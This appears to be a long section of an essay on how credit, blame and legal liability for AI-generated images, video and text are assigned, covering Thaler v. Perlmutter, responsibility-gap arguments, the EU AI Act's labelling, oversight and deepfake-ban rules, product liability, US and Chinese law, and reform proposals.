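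The wording in Epstein and colleagues' second study affected credit and blame in much the same way, but *Credit and blame for AI–generated content* found that personalising a language model affected them differently. Its 1,802 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore judged people who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard model, with a model personalised on their own earlier writing, or with no AI. Users of the personalised model generally got more credit for beneficial results than users of the standard one. Personalisation made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people who used either model more than people who used no AI.

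Personalisation plausibly makes the output more the user's own work, because the model draws on the user's earlier writing, but it does not change whether the user could have read the text before sending it. If participants reasoned this way, they were sensibly applying different standards to credit and blame.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

While Obvious backed away from crediting the machine, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler went to court to have one credited. Thaler had asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and named an AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its author. The Office refused the application, which, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court denies certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, acknowledged that the AI had made the image without traditional human authorship.

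In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld the refusal. It ruled that US copyright law requires a work to be "authored in the first instance by a human being", as quoted in Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026). The judges relied on the Copyright Act's rules for authors, which make no sense for a machine. For example, an author's copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and can pass to a surviving spouse and children.

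Thaler also argued in court that he himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. The judges declined to consider this argument because he had not raised it properly with the Copyright Office. They therefore decided that the machine cannot be an author, but not how much a person must contribute to a generated image to be its author.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). This left the appeal ruling in force but did not endorse its reasoning. The Court has not addressed the issue, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026), and Morgan Lewis notes that the justices could still take it up in another case.

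In a January 2025 report on copyrightability, the Copyright Office gave its own view of how much a person must contribute to hold copyright. A person who uses AI as an aid keeps copyright in their own work. They can claim whatever they wrote or drew that remains visible in the output, any creative changes they make to the output, and a creative selection or arrangement of generated material. But the Office found that, with the systems then generally available, writing prompts was not enough by itself, because prompts did not control how the system turned an idea into a particular picture. Choosing one picture from a series of outputs that the person had not controlled was not enough either.

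The Office's test is how much the person controlled the work, and a person can have control without predicting every detail. Jackson Pollock could not have predicted where every drop of paint would land, but he chose the colours and layers and moved the paint himself.

By this standard, Obvious would probably have a weak claim to US copyright in the face shown in Edmond de Belamy. A random latent code gives a person even less control over a picture than a prompt does. Obvious controlled the range of possible faces by choosing the training portraits, but not the details of this one. The Office's conclusion about prompts does not directly settle how much that choice counts. Obvious would have a better claim to the arrangement of their 11 portraits into a fictional family tree.

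### Was the Creativity Machine an early GAN?

The Creativity Machine also pairs a network that produces things with a network that judges them, and Thaler described it long before 2014. His US patent of 1997, *Device for the Autonomous Generation of Useful Information*, sets out the process:

1. Train one network on examples from some field of knowledge.
2. Disturb that network so that it produces variations on what it learned.
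3. Optionally, pass the results to another network, which has its own training and selects among them.
4. Optionally, feed the judging network's output back to influence the producing network.

Thaler's design resembles a GAN, but its judge serves a different purpose. A GAN's generator starts out producing noise and learns only through the discriminator. Thaler's producing network learns from examples before the judging begins, and the disturbance then makes it depart from them. His judge selects results that are useful or valuable according to its own training, whereas a discriminator measures how real something looks. The discriminator also trains alongside the generator and usually isn't used after training, while Thaler's judge can keep selecting results for as long as the system runs.

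Someone has to decide what the judging network should count as valuable, so the design arguably gives its maker more influence over the results than a basic GAN does. That influence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the machine worked alone. But the patent describes a general design and does not show how much Thaler influenced this particular picture.

### The responsibility gap

A picture can have no author under copyright law and still harm someone. Andreas Matthias's *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) argues that for some harms caused by machines that learn, nobody can justly take the blame. The argument runs roughly as follows:

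1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, and neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it.
3. They therefore lack the control that responsibility requires.
4. The machine cannot bear the responsibility either.
5. So for some of its actions, nobody is responsible.

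Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility do not cover them.

Suppose that the company from the opening example, which published ten thousand generated portraits overnight, downloaded its generator from a research team, and that the portrait resembling a real woman appeared beside an advertisement for an addiction clinic. Her colleagues recognise the face and assume she is a patient. Nobody at the company chose the face or saw it, and the researchers had never heard of the site. On Matthias's argument, it would be unjust to blame any of them.

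The claim about prediction is the weak point. Matthias was especially concerned with machines that go on learning in use, whereas a GAN's generator normally stops changing before release. Its developers can run it as many times as they like and measure how often something goes wrong. If they find that 1 portrait in 5,000 closely resembles a person in the training data, then 10,000 portraits would contain two such faces on average, with an 86% chance of at least one. The company could therefore have known that it was likely to produce a close likeness of someone in the training data, even though nobody could have named the woman in advance.

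A gap in accountability remains for harms that nobody had reason to expect. An agency that published CycleGAN's maps in the spring of 2017 could hardly have known that they contained recoverable photographs. After Chu and colleagues described the hidden code later that year, an agency using the same method would have had much less excuse. Such gaps close as people learn what to test for, provided developers are expected to keep up with others' findings.

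#### Too many people

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, which is almost the reverse of Matthias's. Many people contribute to a harm, and it is hard to say which of them should answer for it. Thompson was writing about government officials, but his description fits the portrait case well. A photographer uploaded the woman's picture. One researcher collected it, and another published the trained network. At the company, an engineer wrote the script that posted the portraits, and a manager decided to skip the review. Each can blame someone else, and each knew only part of what was happening.

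The difficulty here is missing information and unassigned duties, which a company can address. If the company has recorded that the manager knew about the risk and had the job of approving publication, the manager's responsibility is fairly clear. The engineer may share some of it. The photographer probably has none, because they could not have foreseen this.

Without such records, people may blame whoever is closest to the harm. Madeleine Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". Epstein and colleagues mention her term and give the example of a passenger who shouts at an airline's desk clerk about a cancelled flight. If the company gave a moderator a second and a half to check each portrait, that moderator would be in the same position.

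#### Releasing something unpredictable

Another reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a result they did not control if they chose to create the risk of it. Someone who throws bricks off a roof without looking does not choose whom they hit, but is to blame when a brick hits somebody. Similarly, the company chose to publish portraits without checking them. Their unpredictability is a poor excuse, because it was a reason to check them.

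This seems the strongest reply in the woman's case, but it needs a limit. Every generator can produce something harmful, and if release alone were enough for blame, a developer who had taken every sensible precaution would be as much to blame as one who had taken none. Blame depends on how likely and how serious the harm was, and on what the company could have done about it at reasonable cost. It could have checked each portrait against the training faces, or used photographs of models who had agreed to appear.

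The reply also applies less strongly to the researchers. They created part of the risk, but the harm required a further decision by the company. They would deserve more blame if they had found the 1-in-5,000 rate and not disclosed it, because the company could not have considered it when making that decision.

#### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition in 2018, with two conditions. The system must respond to people's relevant moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it.

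The portrait site fails the first condition. One reason not to publish a face is that it belongs to a real person who has not agreed, and nothing in the system responded to that reason. The discriminator rewarded resemblance to the training portraits, which was, if anything, the opposite of what the woman needed. A filter that blocked faces too close to the training data would make the system at least partly responsive to that reason. The site also fails the second condition if the manager who approved publication did not know that generators can reproduce real faces, whatever the manager's job title.

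People can have this kind of control without choosing individual pictures, which makes it a more realistic standard for a generator than Matthias's prediction requirement. But it describes how a system and the people around it should be arranged, so a failure to meet it doesn't show who is to blame. The company would still have to ask who released the site in that condition and whether they should have known better.

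### Do credit and blame need the same degree of control?

Suppose another of the ten thousand portraits is so beautiful that it wins a prize. The manager deserves little credit for it, because the manager did not choose the face, notice it or do anything to make it beautiful. Yet the manager had the same control over the portrait that harmed the woman, and seems clearly to blame for that one.

Credit and blame depend on control over different things. A person deserves credit for a picture's good qualities only if they contributed to them through choices, skill or effort, but they can deserve blame for a harm simply because they could and should have prevented it. The manager could have prevented the harm by delaying publication, but a delay would not have improved any portrait.

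Selection lies somewhere in between. If the manager had looked through all ten thousand and picked the beautiful one, they would deserve some credit for taste. They would also be fully to blame for publishing a face that any reasonable person would have recognised as a celebrity's. They would be much less to blame for a fault no reviewer could see, such as a resemblance to a stranger, unless they had skipped a test that would have found it.

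Users and developers would carry the blame for a generator's failures while getting little credit for its successes. This may seem unfair, but people already accept similar arrangements elsewhere. A restaurant owner who buys a dessert from a supplier gets little praise for the recipe but still deserves blame for serving it spoiled. Publishing something also exposes other people to a risk they did not choose, while withholding praise does not harm them.

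Even with this difference, no one can claim credit for a quality of an output and refuse blame for the same quality. An artist who says that a strange expression on a generated face was a deliberate choice can't later blame the machine when the sitter's family objects to it. *Beyond ethics and aesthetics* reaches a compatible conclusion, that artists who describe AI as a collaborator remain the main source of intention and accountability even when the system appears partly autonomous.

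## What do the law and current proposals require of makers and users?

A person who publishes a generated video can deserve blame for it but have no legal duty to label it, remove it or pay for the harm. In the EU, these duties depend on each party's role, and one video can involve several parties.

Suppose an advertising agency, working for a company that sells a sleeping pill, uses an online generator to make a video of a well-known cardiologist recommending the pill. The cardiologist is real and never agreed to this. The agency posts the video on a very large social network. The duties below are the same whether or not the generator's developers used a discriminator.

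### From the generator to the platform

Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers to label deepfakes since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain this requirement. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

| Party | Duty under Article 50 | Other law that matters here |
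|---|---|---|
| Provider of the generator | Mark the video in a machine-readable format | Data protection |
| Agency, as deployer | Label the video so that viewers notice | Data protection, image rights and advertising law |
| Company selling the pill | None, if it left the use of AI to the agency | Advertising law |
| Social network | None, if it only distributes the video | The Digital Services Act |
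| Private user who makes a similar video for fun | None | National law, such as image rights and defamation |

The agency is the deployer because it decided to use the system and how. The employee who typed the prompt has no separate duty. The agency can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, since viewers would need software to find it. The agency's own label has to be visible or audible by the time each viewer first encounters the video. If people are likely to start watching halfway through, a notice at the beginning is not enough.

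Labelling the video does not make it lawful. The agency is processing a living person's data, so it needs a legal basis, and it must respect the cardiologist's rights over their own image. An advertisement with a fake medical endorsement is probably also misleading, even with a label.

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. The measures it lists include prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video, even those made without AI. A platform also risks losing its protection from liability if it learns that a video is illegal and leaves it up. If the platform offers a suitable labelling tool, an agency that posts a video there can use the tool to meet its own labelling duty.

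The rules leave a large gap for private users. For example, the European Commission takes the view that the deployer's duty does not cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and spreads them on social media. The anonymous hobbyist in the opening example would therefore not have to label anything unless the site brought in regular income.

The fines may also matter less than they seem. For a small or medium-sized company, the maximum is the lower, not the higher, of €15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, so if the agency has a turnover of €1 million, it faces at most €30,000. A fine would also not compensate the cardiologist, who can complain to the authorities.

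#### Does an invented face count?

The AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, recording or video that AI has made or altered, that resembles "existing" people, things, places or events, and that someone could wrongly take to be genuine or true. The Commission considers it enough that the person shown could plausibly exist, so the definition can cover StyleGAN's faces even though they normally belong to nobody.

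On this reading, the company that filled its advertising site with ten thousand generated portraits would have to label them if visitors were likely to take them for photographs. This serves the rule's purpose, since a fake customer can mislead people just as a fake celebrity can. But it stretches the word "existing", which a court might interpret more narrowly.

Works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional still need a disclosure, but it can appear where it does not spoil the work. Minor edits such as colour correction and noise reduction normally do not create a deepfake.

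### When human review replaces the label

Article 50(4) also covers AI-generated or manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This includes a summary of a council decision or an article comparing diets for a disease, but not a fantasy novel. Unlike a deepfake, such text needs no label if it has undergone human review or editorial control, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

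Under the Commission's standard for review, the reviewer must know the subject and deliberately examine the substance, including the facts. An editor must be able to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval do not count, and neither does an editorial policy that nobody applied to the text. If one AI system writes an article, another edits it and a person corrects only the grammar, the publisher must label it.

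The exemption no longer applies if software changes the substance of an article after an editor has approved it. For example, a website's software might do this while rewriting two paragraphs of an article about a new vaccine to make them shorter. The publisher can then label the article or have someone review the new version.

The publisher must also make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility. It can name an organisation or job title instead of an individual. This gives readers someone to complain to, which is the first part of accountability, but not a right to an explanation.

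Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether an editor actually reviewed the text. An editor who approves 200 generated summaries in an eight-hour day spends an average of 2.4 minutes on each. That might be enough to compare a short summary with its source article, but hardly enough to check a medical claim. A record of approval would be weak evidence that the editor had examined the text, just as submission was for the students who handed in AI-drafted reports almost unedited. Records of corrections, notes on sources and the time spent would be better evidence.

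### Should images and text have different rules?

The rule for images is easier to defend, because a realistic generated video looks like a recording and review cannot make it one. The Commission's examples include a synthetic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees on the year's results. Even if the results are correct and the executive approved every word, viewers would be wrong to think they had watched the executive speak.

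An editor can usually check an article's claims against other evidence. If the claims are true, it matters less whether a person or a model drafted them. The exemption also gives readers a named party who is responsible for the content, which a label would not.

Some text serves as a record, as a video does. If a model writes up an interview and invents a quotation from a mayor, readers will take the quotation as evidence of what the mayor said. If the editor checks the other facts but misses the quotation, the publisher may still be exempt from labelling the article. Readers also can't tell whether an unlabelled article is human writing, reviewed AI writing or a breach of the law.

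A newspaper that carefully reconstructs a real event must give its video the same basic label as a video of an invented event, so viewers may wrongly conclude that the real event did not happen. The newspaper can reduce this problem by explaining what it reconstructed and what evidence it used.

On balance, the stricter rule for images seems justified. The exemption for text is too broad where it covers passages presented as a quotation, a transcript or a witness statement. Requiring publishers to check such passages against an original recording or document would be better than labelling every article in which a model helped with the wording.

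### What must a human overseer be able to do?

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns oversight while a system is in use. It applies only to high-risk systems, and requires providers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities that the overseer must have, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. For a radiologist using the scan translator from the tumour experiment, they would work out roughly as follows:

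| The overseer must be able to | Could the radiologist do this? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | In part. The provider can disclose the share of tumours in each training set, but a false tumour may look normal |
| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output | Yes, although awareness may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Often not, without a real T1 scan |
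| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Yes |
| Intervene in the system or stop it safely | Yes |

Article 14 is therefore easier to satisfy when a stop button helps than when the error is invisible. A provider could meet it more convincingly by building in a way to get outside evidence, such as a prompt for the hospital to take real T1 scans of a random sample of patients. Article 14 does not require a person to inspect every output, and it sets no minimum time for each inspection.

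Few generators will fall under Article 14. A tool for inventing portraits would not, for example. The article would probably cover a translator or virtual-staining tool sold for diagnosis, through medical-device regulation. It would probably also cover a language model trained to imitate another model's answers, if a company sold it for ranking job applicants.

The EU AI Act's oversight rules could apply to a face upscaler if a provider built it into a system for identifying people from a distance. Two competent people must normally verify each identification such a system makes, separately, before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this in areas such as policing and border control. The second check would add little if both people compared a suspect with the same face invented by the upscaler. They would also need the original low-resolution picture and a warning that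 many different faces could have produced it.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed it until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

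The delay could last much longer for some systems. If a provider lawfully sells even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for medical devices where the existing device rules give at least equal protection. In 2032, a private clinic could therefore still be using a scan translator that never had to meet Article 14, although medical-device law would apply throughout.

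### Systems the EU has banned

Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has banned certain AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) supported adding sexualised deepfakes to the list of banned practices because existing laws, such as the Digital Services Act, mainly deal with how platforms spread the images. The new rules apply at an earlier stage, to the companies that supply the systems.

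A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such material, as with "nudification" apps. A provider also breaks it if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from a general system without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Suitable measures include cleaning the training data, refusing certain prompts and filtering the outputs.

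A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for this purpose, so accidental outputs do not breach it. The rule on intimate images applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people, which excludes a nude picture of an invented adult. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for a missing label.

Providers that speed up a model by distillation should test its safeguards again, because safeguards that worked in the original may not work in the faster version. As described earlier, SD3.5 Turbo produced more nudity than the slower original in response to explicit prompts, and a method for removing unwanted concepts worked less well on it. Those tests did not include prompts for pictures of real people, so they do not show a breach.

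The rules are less clear for open models. Someone who retrains a downloaded generator at length has presumably made a significant technical change, for which the provider is not responsible. But a user may need only a small add-on file that anyone can download and install in a minute. The European Union did not say whether installing such a file counts as a significant change, and the answer could determine how much protection the ban gives. The regulation does let authorities consider how a provider released its model when they judge whether the provider's corrective measures were reasonable.

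It is also unclear whether the ban covers a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate at home, because the AI Act excludes purely personal use. National criminal law may cover this, and the app's supplier can still be in breach.

### Who pays for the harm?

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, sets out the EU's new rules on compensation, which fines and bans do not provide. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules.

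The directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it online. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Suppose a company starts selling the scan translator for diagnosis in 2029. It adds a tumour to a healthy patient's scan, and a surgeon operates. The patient's claim might proceed like this:

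1. The patient gives the court enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the share of tumours in each training set. The company may have to compile this from its files, and the court can protect its trade secrets.
3. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the translator was defective. It also does so if the translator broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
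4. Once the defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause such injuries.
5. If the case is still too technically difficult to prove, the patient has to show only that a defect, or its role in the injury, is likely.

The company can challenge each presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under its control. That would be difficult here, because Cohen and colleagues described the problem in 2018. It does not matter whether anyone at the company had read their paper. A warning in the manual might not help, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

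These rules help with the opacity of machine learning, since the patient does not have to explain how the generator works. They help less when records are missing, because a company must disclose only evidence it has. A company that deleted its discriminator's checkpoints might have nothing to hand over and might avoid the presumption that applies when a company refuses to disclose evidence. The patient could still rely on the fifth step. The rules would work better if the law told developers which training records to keep.

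If the translator included a generator that researchers had published free of charge and outside any commercial activity, the company, not the researchers, would be liable for faults in that generator. This seems sensible, because the company chose to sell it for diagnosis and could test it first.

#### The harms that product liability leaves out

Most of the harms in the cardiologist's case fall outside the directive. It covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and to data not used for professional purposes. It does not cover invasion of privacy, discrimination or purely financial loss on their own. The content of a media file is also not a product, so a viewer who fell ill after taking the pill could not bring a product claim over the video, though they might have one against the maker of the pill.

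The cardiologist would instead claim under data protection law, which allows compensation for distress, or under national law on image rights. These claims should be fairly simple, because the agency made the video deliberately. The woman whose face appeared among the ten thousand portraits would have more trouble, because she might have to show that the company was careless and that a proper check would have caught her portrait.

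The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, was meant to help in cases like hers. If a claimant showed fault, courts could have presumed under certain conditions that the fault led to the AI system's output. They could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it formally did so that October. Claims like hers therefore still depend heavily on national law.

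Even the withdrawn proposal would not have solved her main problem, because she would still have had to prove fault, and its disclosure rules would not have covered a generator that only makes portraits.

### The United States and China

The US has no general federal law on labelling generated content. Its TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, covers the publication of intimate images rather than the systems that make them. The act makes it a federal crime, subject to certain conditions, to knowingly publish a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images published without consent, whether real or fake, within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

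China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* are much broader and have applied since 1 September 2025. They require generation services to put a hidden label in the file's metadata, and a visible or audible one on content that could mislead people. Users who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata and mark a post as generated if they find a hidden label, as possibly generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected of being generated if they detect other signs.

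| | EU | US TAKE IT DOWN Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone label the cardiologist's video? | Yes, the agency | No | Yes, and the platform must check |
| Must private users label deepfakes? | No | No | Yes, they must declare them |
| Can editorial review remove the need to label text? | Yes | No labelling duty | No equivalent exemption |
| What about intimate deepfakes? | Ban on certain systems and their use | Criminal penalties and removal within 48 hours | Other laws apply |

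The American law is the most practical of the three for a victim who wants an image taken down, because it sets a deadline and does not require the victim to find out who made the image. But it protects platforms that remove material in good faith, so they have little reason to resist a mistaken or malicious request, and it does nothing to make generators safer.

China's rules come closest to covering a video's whole path from the generator to the viewer. A service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility, but it must keep a record for at least six months. Such records could identify the person behind a harmful video, which the EU's code on marking does not provide for. But in China the state can use them against critics as well as fraudsters. An EU version would need to require a court order before anyone could see a user's identity.

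### Proposals that go further

#### Strict liability for harmful outputs

A strict liability rule could go beyond the Product Liability Directive by making whoever operates a generator pay for the harm it causes, even if the software had no defect. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended such a rule for operators of high-risk AI systems. A law could extend the rule to outputs that unlawfully invade someone's privacy.

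The case for strict liability is that operators choose how much to generate as well as how carefully. If the ten thousand portraits include an average of two close likenesses, and each does €5,000 of harm, the expected harm is €10,000. A filter that costs €3,000 and catches 80% of the likenesses reduces this to €2,000. The portraits earn €4,000 in advertising. A company liable only for carelessness can buy the filter, make a profit of €1,000 and leave the victims to bear the remaining €2,000. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose €1,000, so it would not publish the portraits. That is the better result, because the remaining harm exceeds the profit.

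Deliberate misuse is a serious difficulty. If the maker of a general video generator had to pay whenever a customer made a fraudulent video, honest customers would pay higher prices, and the maker might refuse lawful satire to be safe. Makers of open models could not monitor how people used them. It would be fairer to hold the business that publishes the outputs strictly liable, and to hold makers liable for defects and missing safeguards. EU countries could adopt this approach for privacy violations, but the Product Liability Directive generally prevents them from adopting stricter rules on defective products.

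#### Compulsory insurance

Strict liability is of little use to a victim if the company has no money. The Parliament's 2020 recommendation therefore also included compulsory insurance. Insurers would have a reason to charge less to companies that tested their generators, and might refuse to cover those that kept no records.

One faulty model can cause many insurance claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a given year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never face more than 25. If all the hospitals use the same scan translator, and the 1% is the chance that a shared fault is discovered, the insurer will face no claims in most years but 1,000 in the year the fault is found. The average is the same, but the insurer needs far larger reserves. Insurance looks more workable for separate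 mistakes by deployers than for faults in a widely used model, unless governments or reinsurers share the largest losses.

#### Independent audits

EU law already requires outside checks of some systems. Many medical devices need an independent assessment, and the July amendment includes generative AI among the technologies for which assessors can seek designation. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest platforms. The EU could go further and require audits of any widely used generator, even if it is not high-risk.

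Auditors whom developers hire and pay may be reluctant to criticise them, but a regulator could assign the auditors and collect the fees. Weak tests are a harder problem. An auditor could certify a generator as private after using a membership test that would not have detected a leak in any generator, and the developer could then present the certificate in court as proof of care. Mandatory audits should therefore include the controls described earlier, such as running the same test on a generator that is known to leak. The certificate should also state which version the auditor tested, because the developer may replace that version a week later.

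#### Matching review to reviewers

Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models and organised their findings into four layers: the origin of the model and its data, the application's logic, human oversight, and governance and redress. They found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the outputs, what evidence the reviewers have and whether they can overrule the system. Article 14 also leaves much of this unspecified.

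The framework from Chaturvedi and colleagues covers how to set the threshold at which software flags an output for review. They regard this as a decision about accountability as well as a technical one, and want the reasons recorded. The same should apply to the staining checker described earlier, even though it is not a language model.

Such a framework lets an organisation match the volume of review to what its reviewers can handle. Suppose a laboratory generates 3,000 stained images a day and its checker flags 2% of them, or 60. A proper review takes ten minutes, so a pathologist with six hours available can review 36. The laboratory could add a second pathologist or generate only 1,800 images. It could also move the threshold so that the checker flags only 36, but then 24 images that are currently flagged would go through without review.

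The main weakness of a capacity rule is that an organisation can satisfy it by looking for fewer problems, and managers under pressure to save money are likely to do so. The rule should therefore set the acceptable risk and then limit how many outputs the organisation may release with the reviewers it has.

The framework has also not been tested in practice, and Chaturvedi and colleagues describe it as a synthesis of existing evidence, not a validated tool. Their abstract gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, although the July amendment had already postponed them. A hospital could test the capacity rule without waiting for the law by limiting each reviewer's workload and comparing the serious errors that reach patients before and after the change.
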